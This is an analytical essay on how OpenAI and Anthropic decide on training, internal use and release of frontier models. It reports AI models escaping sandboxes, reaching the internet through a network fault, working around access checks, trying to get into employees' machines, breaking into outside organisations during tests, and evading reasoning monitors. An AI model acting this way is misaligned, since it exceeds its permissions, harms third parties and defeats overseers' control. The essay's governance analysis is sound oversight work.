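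The argument depends on its parts being independent, but a model that has learned to cheat will probably also be better at escaping a sandbox and at appearing innocent to a monitor, so the parts may fail together. In the guidelines, OpenAI also suggests testing the sandbox by letting saved copies of the frontier model attack it, "subject to a safety analysis". This test is itself dangerous, which creates a new approval problem because someone has to accept the analysis before the test begins.

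A safety case needs a reviewer who can reject it. In nuclear power, the reviewer is usually a regulator. For a training run at OpenAI, it would be someone inside the company, unless the law or a contract provides otherwise. OpenAI presented the guidelines as early ones and was still working on a framework to codify them. They covered only reinforcement learning, not the point at which staff start to use a model. IT之家 reports that in November OpenAI described safety cases as a process that requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training and slows releases.

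Apollo Research, one of the four outside assessors OpenAI engaged in November, will examine four claims from a safety case. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reproduces them: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a clean record of internal use would prove very little if a model could plan subversion without leaving signs in its reasoning.

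### November 2026: a review between stages

OpenAI gave its most complete description of its process so far in a post on 18 November. Before a model moves from one stage to the next, it must undergo a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI says it will stop training or hold back the release if the evidence does not meet the standard.

| Stage | What happens before or on entry | Main protections during the stage |
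| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Training without a live internet connection, inside a sandbox, a virtual machine and a network boundary | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Tests of alignment and of how easily monitors can follow the model; misuse classifiers in the same configuration as for the public | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | More safety tests, automated attacks on the safeguards, outside testing for the most capable models, a system card | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the event |

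During research, OpenAI relies on containment because, it says, it can't yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. It has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox. When a model is deployed internally, it leaves the sandbox and can interact with the systems OpenAI uses to build its products, so safety depends much more on the model behaving well. Before this step, OpenAI tests the model for particular failures, such as getting round security restrictions. It also replays records of real work from Codex, its coding tool, to see how the new model would have acted. Employees who use Codex must generally also use Auto-Review, a feature that flags risky actions and refers them back to the user.

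The post is less definite about who decides. OpenAI writes that determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. The word "may" could simply be meant to spare a senior committee from reviewing minor variants, which are probably most of the models that move from one stage to the next. But unless there is also a rule about when review is compulsory, the staff running a project decide whether it is reviewed. They would most likely skip the review for a model they thought unimpressive, and OpenAI wrongly judged a model to be unimpressive in July.

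OpenAI uses similar wording in its Frontier Governance Framework, where risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". This wording helpfully allows early assessment, but it doesn't require anyone to approve the model at that stage.

The tests used as evidence for the review are useful for choosing between two models, but less useful for predicting how often either will misbehave once staff have it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, although the researchers had expected them to behave better under observation. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use.

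OpenAI had to apply the new approach before it published the post. On 20 September a model in training exploited a network fault and reached the internet, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Before resuming, it added blocks in two independent layers. Adding them was a clear condition that engineers could verify, like the move to the new environment in August.

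### The long-horizon model that staff lost and got back

The best-documented decision about internal use predates these reforms. OpenAI gave a limited group of staff a model for long-running tasks, then withdrew it for a time. The company had used the same model to disprove the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. OpenAI published its account of the episode on 20 July.

This model often kept trying when it ran into a restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user. In one case, staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public post. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox so it could post publicly. In another case, it worked around a check that had blocked it from seeing other people's private solutions, and told the user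 it was doing so.

OpenAI's controls had checked one action at a time, so each of the model's steps could pass even though no one would have approved the result. The company built new tests before it restored access. It also trained the model to retain instructions over long sessions, since its failure to do so had been part of the problem, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it.

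When this monitor pauses a session, the user reviews what happened and decides whether the model may continue. This is one of the few approvals that OpenAI assigns to an identifiable person. There is some reason to give it to users, since they know best what they asked for. But the user is also the person who most wants the task finished, and someone who has waited two days for a result will be tempted to treat the alarm as false.

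To decide whether staff could use the model again, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no figures, and it acknowledges that the model doesn't always repeat its original actions in a replay, so some sessions may have gone well by chance.

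The judgement of severity is also open to question. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to get into other employees' machines without a good reason, but failed. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop, which did no harm only because the command timed out. These incidents were minor in terms of damage, but they look more serious as evidence of what the model will attempt.

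OpenAI says that "we" suspended access and later restored it, without mentioning the Safety Advisory Group, the CISO or any other officer. The outcome was still fairly good. OpenAI began with a small group, noticed the trouble, stopped, and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. But it applied the lesson narrowly, which is hard to excuse. By early July it was monitoring whole sessions of this model while running a different model without monitoring in the test that led to the Hugging Face incident.

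### Anthropic's review before internal deployment

Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that it had developed but not released a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Because Model 2 has not been launched, it has no customers who might notice its faults, and Anthropic has not published a launch-day system card for it. If staff use such a model, the company's review before internal deployment is the main check on it. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so outsiders may learn of an internal model well after work with it has begun.

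Reviewers deciding on a model like this have less evidence to go on than they did a year or two ago. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading, notes that Anthropic still rates the risk from automated research as "low" but with less conviction, because its best task-based tests have saturated. Models now score too close to the top for the tests to distinguish strong models from stronger ones. Automated research happens mostly inside the company, so this weakness affects the review before internal deployment, which needs good tests for this risk.

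Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". TNW reports that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. These ratings depend heavily on judgement, so another company with the same evidence could have left the rating unchanged.

Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft of its risk report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew. The model took 24 minutes and began by pointing out its conflict of interest. This kind of check could catch a sentence that contradicts the company's files, but it can't replace a person who can refuse to approve a deployment. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi was glad of how much alarming detail Anthropic had volunteered and called the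 report a moderately positive update, provided the company wasn't silently leaving out the worst.

Anthropic failed to notice a gap in the bioweapon filters on contractors' conversations for eleven months. After finding it, the company revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The episode shows how an approval can rely on safeguards that are not fully in place. Anthropic had adopted the filters as a condition for releasing its models, but no one had checked every route by which people could reach those models, including the one contractors used.

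On 31 August Anthropic reported that it had halted evaluations and paused some of its training environments. Here, too, earlier approvals were out of date, and reviewers had left them in place after dismissing correct warnings. A training environment is usually approved when it is added to the collection, and the model that later trains in it may be much better at exploiting a fault than any model the reviewer had in mind. A pause gives staff a reason to re-examine what they have already approved.

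### Tests on somebody else's servers

When an outside evaluator tests a model, the evaluator and the developer each approve part of the test. The developer supplies the model and agrees to lower its safeguards. The evaluator builds the test environment, connects it to outside networks or leaves it connected, and writes the instructions on what the model may do. Each may assume that the other has handled what it doesn't see.

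Gioino reports that Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations during outside tests, while running without the monitoring and classifiers that Anthropic uses on its public versions. Meta and Google also disclosed breaches during tests in 2026. Some of the year's cases came from tests by Irregular, which assesses the security risks of AI models for their developers.

Anthropic's account of the set-up that failed at its evaluator explains what went wrong but doesn't identify anyone whose approval the test had needed. Someone at Anthropic must have agreed to hand over a model without its usual classifiers, and someone at the evaluator must have considered the environment ready. Quite possibly, both did their own part properly as they understood it, and neither had the job of asking whether this model was safe in that environment.

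The argument for holding the developer responsible is stronger than the argument for holding the evaluator responsible. The developer knows the model best and decides which safeguards to remove. It can also veto any outside test by refusing to supply the model until it has seen proof that the environment is sealed. There is still a fair argument for holding the evaluator responsible, because it controls the network and a developer can't inspect every server that a contractor runs. Anthropic relied on this argument when it said that its internal security had not contributed to the failure. The organisations that Claude broke into had not consented and had no say at any point.

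Anthropic in effect accepted this when it changed its rules. It now wants someone to verify before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and it wants the model to try to escape under supervision before the real runs start. If a test can't begin until that check is complete, the check works as a sign-off. It would work better if Anthropic's own staff carried it out, or at least saw the result, because an evaluator that has misconfigured its environment may also misread its own check of that environment. One such mistake can affect several developers if they send their models to the same evaluator.

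### The complaint that safeguards are missing inside the companies

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, drew a general conclusion from these cases at a briefing in Washington on 29 September. Chan told reporters that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought that running models with "cyber safeguards off" and too little adversarial testing was potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents, though he didn't say which. Judging by the incidents, he said, the evaluations that companies publish may not represent how they use their models. He and Manning had worked with people at the labs on a paper about AI that accelerates its own development, published the day before, whose co-authors included Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

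OpenAI and Anthropic had already acknowledged that safeguards were off in the tests that went wrong. But some safeguards have to be turned off for such tests, so the tests don't show that employees ordinarily work with unprotected models. From the start, OpenAI monitored the long-horizon model that its staff used for real work and restricted who could use it. That model supports Chan's other point better, because OpenAI's evaluations had missed the failures that appeared in daily use.

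OpenAI's November rules are in effect a reply to him, though the company didn't present them as one. It now monitors its frontier models in nearly all uses inside and outside the company, including every internal use that involves tools. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* adds that this includes all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, the two areas where a gap had done the most damage. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which discusses the system card for OpenAI's November models, likewise describes controls on internal use that resemble those on public use.

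If OpenAI does all this, critics can no longer say it lacks internal safeguards, but the system card is less reassuring about how well they work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings matter because a review before internal deployment gets most of its evidence from tests and monitoring. OpenAI also calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it has deployed externally at the High level for AI self-improvement, which doesn't rule out an earlier model at that level that only its staff have used.

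## The decision to release a model

Before OpenAI could offer GPT-6.2 Astra to customers, someone had to decide that the remaining risk was acceptable. OpenAI has much more detailed rules for this decision than for testing or internal use. They cover which reports staff must write, who reads them and who makes the final decision. Anthropic instead organises its approvals mostly around a periodic report on all its models.

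### From test scores to a launch at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers a launch if the model could plausibly reach a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report addresses the risk. This includes every new frontier model that OpenAI intends to release. It can also include an older model, for example if OpenAI wants to publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), since either change could defeat safeguards that worked before. Smaller versions of a model that was below the High threshold are normally exempt.

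Every covered model first goes through automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold in advance, which is a score suggesting that the model may have reached High or Critical. Suppose Heron scores slightly above the threshold on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Staff enter the result in the Capabilities Report and send the report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

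If all the scores had been below their thresholds, the group could have concluded without further testing that Heron was not High. Because one score is above, the group can either find that Heron has reached High or ask for a "deep dive", which is slower and relies more on people. Examples include attempts by experts to misuse the model, tests by an outside evaluator, and laboratory studies in biology.

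The group weighs all the evidence, including the quality of the tests, so the score alone doesn't determine its finding. This lets the group discount a bad test, but it also makes it easier to explain away an unwelcome result. An outsider who sees only the finding can't easily tell which happened.

OpenAI starts work on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for the group's finding. For each way the harm could happen, staff choose a safeguard, a way to measure whether it works, and the result it has to achieve. For instance, a criminal might split an attack on a hospital into many innocent-looking requests to Heron. The safeguard could be a monitor that checks a customer's requests together, and the measure could be how often people hired to attack it get past it.

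The Safeguards Report combines all this with an estimate of the residual risk. OpenAI expects most launches to need few new safeguards because they can reuse earlier ones. Reuse saves a lot of work, but a mistake in one report can carry over into later launches.

The group next judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend the launch, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them too weak and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. OpenAI wants these requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. A committee that could ask for anything probably needs such an instruction. But it puts the burden on the people who want to slow a launch, and the people who set the launch date have no matching instruction.

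The recommendation then goes to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or to someone he designates, who decides whether to launch and accepts the residual risk for the company. The framework doesn't restrict whom he may designate, so he could in principle choose the head of the product that is waiting for the model. He can also decide without the SAG, whose members the leadership appoints for a year at a time. A member who wants a second term needs the goodwill of the person whose launch the group may have to oppose. The group may ask independent experts to assess the evidence, which could offset some of this pressure, but it doesn't have to.

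For major launches, OpenAI publishes the scope of its tests, the results for each kind of danger and its reasons for the decision. If the model reaches the High capability threshold, it also describes the safeguards. OpenAI does not commit to publishing the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), so a reader of a system card may never learn if the group advised against the launch.

### When a competitor has already released something worse

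Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what other companies' models already pose. If a rival releases a model that hacks as well as Heron but has no safeguards, criminals will use that model instead. Strict safeguards on Heron then protect fewer people than before and still inconvenience honest customers.

In this situation, OpenAI allows itself to lower the safeguards it requires, but it must first rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a model without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. Heron's safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's, and OpenAI must share information that supports this.

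The public acknowledgement is the easiest of these conditions for an outsider to check. Requiring OpenAI to keep stronger safeguards than its rival achieves little if the rival has none. Most of the protection therefore depends on OpenAI's own judgement that the overall risk won't rise much, which is hard to judge well. Two unguarded models may pose more risk than one, for example if they are good at finding different flaws.

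A rival's release can also influence a launch without OpenAI invoking the clause. The SAG considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The clause's conditions, including the public acknowledgement, don't apply to this judgement.

### How long the tests should take

OpenAI's framework sets no minimum period for testing. Press reports in 2024 claimed that the company had cut short its safety tests of the GPT-4o model, and reports in 2025 again claimed that it had cut tests short. OpenAI denied that it had cut corners.

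OpenAI made a general case for faster testing in the framework it published in April 2025. It said it could now improve its models' abilities with less training, so it was releasing new models more often and relied mainly on automated tests to keep up. If most of the testing is automated, the number of days between a model's final version and its launch is a bad measure of the testing's quality. It is a better measure for the deep dives, since an outside expert can't do a month's work in a week.

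Anthropic had a similar dispute over testing time in February 2025, and its outcome is better documented. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, members of the safety team warned chief executive Dario Amodei shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He postponed the launch and told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

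The decision, which Amodei called painful, shows that a warning from the safety team could delay a launch even when delay was expensive. But the delay was short, and the tests did not confirm the fear. If they had, Anthropic would have had to build stronger safeguards, weaken the model or hold it back for much longer.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced the harder version of this problem in August 2026, when it had evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, with suitable tools and no human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

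| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Place in the procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused internal work on it | Early warning, before a formal finding |
| 18 August | Announced a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, with Astra work still restricted | Preparation of safeguards and of the rules for judging them |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical | Finding on the threshold |
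| 3 September | Began a restricted rollout | Decision to release |

The pause on 7 August was close to what the framework required. The framework requires additional safeguards during development for any model that has reached Critical or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it.

After that, the written rules gave little guidance, because they contained no safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it had such a model. It had announced the rewrite two weeks before it had one. Constantin reports that by then OpenAI had concluded that the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

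It is unclear whether OpenAI published the new framework before it released Astra. In late September the company was still working on a framework to codify its guidelines for training runs, which suggests at least this part of the new rules came after the release.

Missing the date would not in itself have broken a rule, because OpenAI had written only that it expected to make the update. The firm requirement was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and a company can specify safeguards in an internal document. OpenAI had paused work, moved it into stricter sandboxes and introduced compulsory monitoring, so it could reasonably argue that it was following the framework.

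That argument is difficult to check without a published standard. Writing one while a finished model is waiting for approval is also awkward, because the people writing it know exactly what the model can pass. But people writing the standard in 2025 would have known much less about how such a model behaves, and would probably have missed some of the weaknesses that the break-in at Hugging Face exposed.

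The rollout came only two days after the Critical finding. Most of the work on safeguards had presumably taken place before the finding, as the procedure allows. Under the framework, the SAG still had to judge whether Astra's safeguards and limits on access reduced the risk enough, and Altman or his delegate had to accept the remaining risk.

OpenAI lists restricting access among its defences against misuse. It can verify customers' identities, set special terms for the most dangerous abilities, limit how much each customer can use the model and widen access in stages while it watches for abuse. These measures make it harder for a criminal to get hold of Astra, but they don't help much if the model does something harmful while working for a trustworthy customer.

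### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour.

Screening customers cannot stop a model from acting without permission, which may explain why OpenAI released a model it had designated as Critical but held back its successor. A bank that passes every identity check could still give GPT-6.1 Astra an ordinary task and find that the model had entered systems it had no permission to use.

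The Preparedness Framework addresses the risk that a model will cause severe harm on its own, though less precisely than it addresses capabilities. OpenAI can argue that a model won't cause such harm by claiming that the model reliably follows instructions, even vague ones, and that those instructions rule out the harm. Evidence against this claim includes attempts to escape from a container (a kind of sandbox) or lies told to appease a user. But the framework has no equivalent of the High and Critical levels for a model's tendency to overstep, so someone has to decide how much unauthorised behaviour is too much without a figure to go by.

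According to KTVU, the researchers raised the alarm, so the case is some evidence that specialists at OpenAI could still stop a launch after the summer's reorganisation. The evidence is limited because OpenAI had already halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models after the escape on 20 September, and an executive would have found it hard to justify a launch during that halt.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed within two months. Its system card still reported that the model evaded monitors better than its predecessor in some tests. OpenAI evidently considered the remaining problems manageable, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did not set a rule that such problems must be resolved before launch.

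### Anthropic's two approvers

The procedure in version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) centres on the Risk Report. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then check it for weak methods, gaps in the argument and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a post that Jared Kaplan took over in 2024.

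These two approve the report and make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans to develop or deploy models that depend on it. They then promptly send the report, their decision and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), so the directors and trustees normally learn of the decision after it is made.

Anthropic makes an exception for marginal risk. If it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, and justifies going ahead largely because other companies' models would pose it anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. OpenAI instead attaches conditions to the use of this argument. Anthropic's approach is harder for a chief executive to get round alone, but it applies only if the company admits that marginal risk played a major role in the decision, and the people who draft and approve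 the report are the first to judge whether it did.

If Anthropic releases a model between two Risk Reports, and that model is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, the company must publish a separate analysis of it. The clearest rule on the launch itself is in the list of the officer's duties, which includes approving "relevant" decisions on development and deployment. The policy does not define which decisions are relevant.

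The officer also proposes changes to the policy with the chief executive, interprets it when its meaning is unclear, checks major contracts against it, makes sure the work has enough resources, and receives reports of violations. One person with all these powers can act quickly and can't easily blame someone else. But he may have to decide both what a rule means and whether a launch complies with it.

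Anthropic has added some protection against this. Staff can report a suspected violation to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer, and if the report concerns the officer's own conduct, they must also have the option of reporting to a board member. The board must approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the Trust. But the policy has no rule for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. It also doesn't specify who appoints the officer or who can remove him, which would matter if Amodei wanted to launch a model and the officer refused.

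In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that few parts of the policy matter as much as the vetoes that the two executives, the board and the Trust hold over big advances in capability. The board and the Trust have a veto only when the marginal-risk exception applies.

Set side by side, the two companies' procedures look like this:

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
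| Prepares the evidence | Staff, in a Capabilities Report and, where needed, a Safeguards Report | Internal experts, in a Risk Report |
| Recommends | The SAG | No single body; colleagues and usually outsiders comment on the draft |
| Decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, joined by the board and the LTBT if marginal risk plays a major role |
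| Can reverse the decision | The board | Not stated in the RSP |
| Timing | Before each covered launch | Every three to six months, with a separate analysis for a much more capable model |

OpenAI's rules are better suited to the launch of a single model, because they produce a report and a recommendation on that model. Unlike OpenAI's, Anthropic's rules give a second person a formal part in the decision.

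### The promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, contained a stronger restraint than either procedure. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that it committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment in its general form. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that Anthropic would no longer stop work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one.

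Anthropic's main reason for revising its policy is that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. In a post quoted by City AM, it also argued that governments had come to prioritise competitiveness and economic growth, while safety discussions had made little progress at the federal level. A spokesperson added that the company had always expected to revise the policy quickly.

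An Anthropic employee wrote in a personal post that the company had always been able to change the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But the employee conceded that readers could easily have concluded that Anthropic had made commitments it couldn't drop.

Anthropic promises to delay only for models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If it has such a model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay as long as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own protections are not yet as good. Separately, whatever its own models can do, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match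 any competitor's much better protections if it can do so at similar or lower cost. That promise does not necessarily involve a delay.

None of these promises requires a delay when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless, which is when the public most needs somebody to slow down. This may also be the usual situation. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei describes American AI companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up must be rare.

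In April, Anthropic spelled out in version 3.1 of its policy that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. It did so after readers had asked about this, according to its list of changes. The policy now adds that the company would strongly consider a pause even in situations that its conditional promises don't cover. Nobody could show that the company had broken this statement, because it only describes an attitude.

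thezvi objects that version 3.0 broke promises on which many people had relied when making important decisions. He calls the new text a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time and everything depends on trusting the company. He also thinks Anthropic should try to follow the rules it recommends for the whole industry at least while it is ahead. If it doesn't, he agrees with the commentator Peter Wildeford that its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

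In October, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode raised the dropped commitment again, in a list of actions he thought were at odds with Anthropic's public warnings. Amodei replied at length with his own list, which thezvi summarises in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. It included decisions that had lost the company money or influence, such as delaying its Mythos model, filtering biology requests very strictly and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

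Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts a loss for the sake of safety. It doesn't answer the complaint about the pledge, because a pledge is meant to let outsiders predict what a company will do when the loss is largest. The old pledge was never as firm as it sounded, since the company could rewrite it, but an employee who wanted a launch delayed could point to a rule. Now that employee has to persuade the two approvers that this particular delay would do more good than harm, while Anthropic competes with rivals who can all make the same argument about the dangers of going first.

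### Anthropic crosses its own threshold

The promises to delay started to matter in November 2026. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if overall AI progress is, or is expected to be, at least twice as fast as it was without much help from AI, automation is plausibly responsible for much of the difference, and further acceleration is likely. Anthropic had clarified in July that speeding up researchers isn't enough if other factors keep overall progress steady.

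The evidence had been getting harder to judge for some time. In February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that this conclusion relied on more subjective assessments than it would have liked.

METR, an outside group with access to internal data and staff, then published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it treats as an early warning. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's accompanying study estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described herself as a reader of the study,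 thought the threshold had been crossed.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote the same day that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a report on the company's compliance with its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

On 10 November, shortly before selling shares to the public, Anthropic amended its prospectus to say it had determined that it met the threshold. The prospectus had previously warned that the company "may imminently meet" it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic had stated that this model did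 not meet the threshold, although the company was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the amendment is about where the company's research is heading.

The Financial Times reported on the eve of the share sale that Anthropic had activated part of its RSP. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary, does not identify the part but mentions the amended prospectus alongside the report. The part is therefore most likely the provisions for automated research.

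Those provisions do not stop Anthropic from releasing models. They include ambitious security research, systematic tests of how Claude behaves, attacks on the company's own safeguards, and logs of all critical AI development, which other AI systems search for signs of trouble. Outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports also becomes compulsory. The promises to delay now apply in principle, but only if the state of the competition meets one of their conditions.

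Critics found this inadequate. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while presenting self-improving AI to investors as a competitive advantage. Techkoll stresses that the claim about investors is Tegmark's own. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed a statement about the company's risk-taking that was published the day before the share sale.

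### Anthropic holds back its new models

On 30 November, less than two weeks after the share sale, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he described the delays as costly. Anthropic had delayed some launches because the safeguards against misuse weren't strong enough, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*.

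Anthropic also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. It planned to use the time to build better-protected computing systems and transfer more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work. WPXI reports that the delay will last longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic also planned to wait 14 days before letting a newly trained model help develop later ones. Amodei denied that a particular incident had prompted the training delay, and he still considered a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

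Anthropic had therefore paused nine months after dropping its general promise to do so. This supports the company's claim that it can be cautious without a binding rule. How cautious the pause is depends on which models count as new and advanced. Scripps News reports that Anthropic had continued to update Mythos and its other top model, Fable, in the preceding months. The people who imposed the pause can also lift it when they are satisfied.

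In the same essay, Amodei called for a law that would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. The law would be close to the commitment Anthropic gave up in February, but would also bind its competitors. This fits the company's argument that one developer can't safely stop alone. Until such a law exists, Anthropic's two approvers decide when the safeguards on its next model are good enough.

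## Boards and trusts that can overrule management

OpenAI's board of directors can reverse a release that CEO Sam Altman has ordered. Anthropic's board can dismiss CEO Dario Amodei, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects most of that board's directors.

How much these powers matter depends on practical conditions. Directors need to know about a release before it happens. They need enough technical knowledge to notice a weak safety report, or staff who have that knowledge. They must also be free to object, which is hard for a director who owes their seat to the chief executive or whose own company does business with the lab. Finally, they need the right to delay or reverse a single release. Without that right, they can only dismiss the chief executive or threaten to. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but within days he was back and most of the directors who had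 dismissed him had left the board.

### The Deployment Safety Board and GPT-4

About a year earlier, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee to approve releases, called the Deployment Safety Board. It ranked below both companies' directors, but its history shows how a body with the right to approve releases can fail.

Microsoft tried out GPT-4 in India before this board had reviewed it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the episode in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She didn't think the model itself was a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent because she wanted reliable safety processes in place before the technology became more powerful.

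When another former OpenAI employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, described the tests in India to The New York Times in June 2024, Microsoft first denied that they had used GPT-4. It then confirmed that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of the model without prior review by the joint board. In court, OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree, as her "speculative opinion", that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI. That comparison is a fair point against Musk, but it doesn't explain what happened in India.

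Altman's statements to OpenAI's directors are also disputed. In *The Optimist*, a 2025 biography of Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey writes that he assured them in late 2022 that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one. By Hagey's account, the directors learned of the Indian tests by chance, when an employee stopped a director after a long meeting at which nobody had mentioned them. Courthouse News reports that former directors and an employee testified in Musk's case that they had raised concerns about safety processes.

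OpenAI generally answers criticism from the former directors by citing a law firm's review, which found that a loss of trust, not worries about product safety, led to Altman's dismissal. The two explanations are closely related, because a director who finds that a claimed approval doesn't exist will lose trust even if the product is harmless.

Microsoft was evidently able to start the tests without a recorded approval, so the rule depended on people remembering to follow it. A launch system that blocked any test without a recorded approval would have fixed that, but it would not have helped OpenAI's directors. They seem to have relied on management to tell them what the joint board had approved until one of them asked to see the record.

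### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, with chief executive Sam Altman among its members. The committee made recommendations to the full board, and one of its first tasks was a 90-day review of the company's safety and security processes. A chief executive on such a committee can answer its questions immediately, but the other members have to discuss their doubts about his decisions in front of him.

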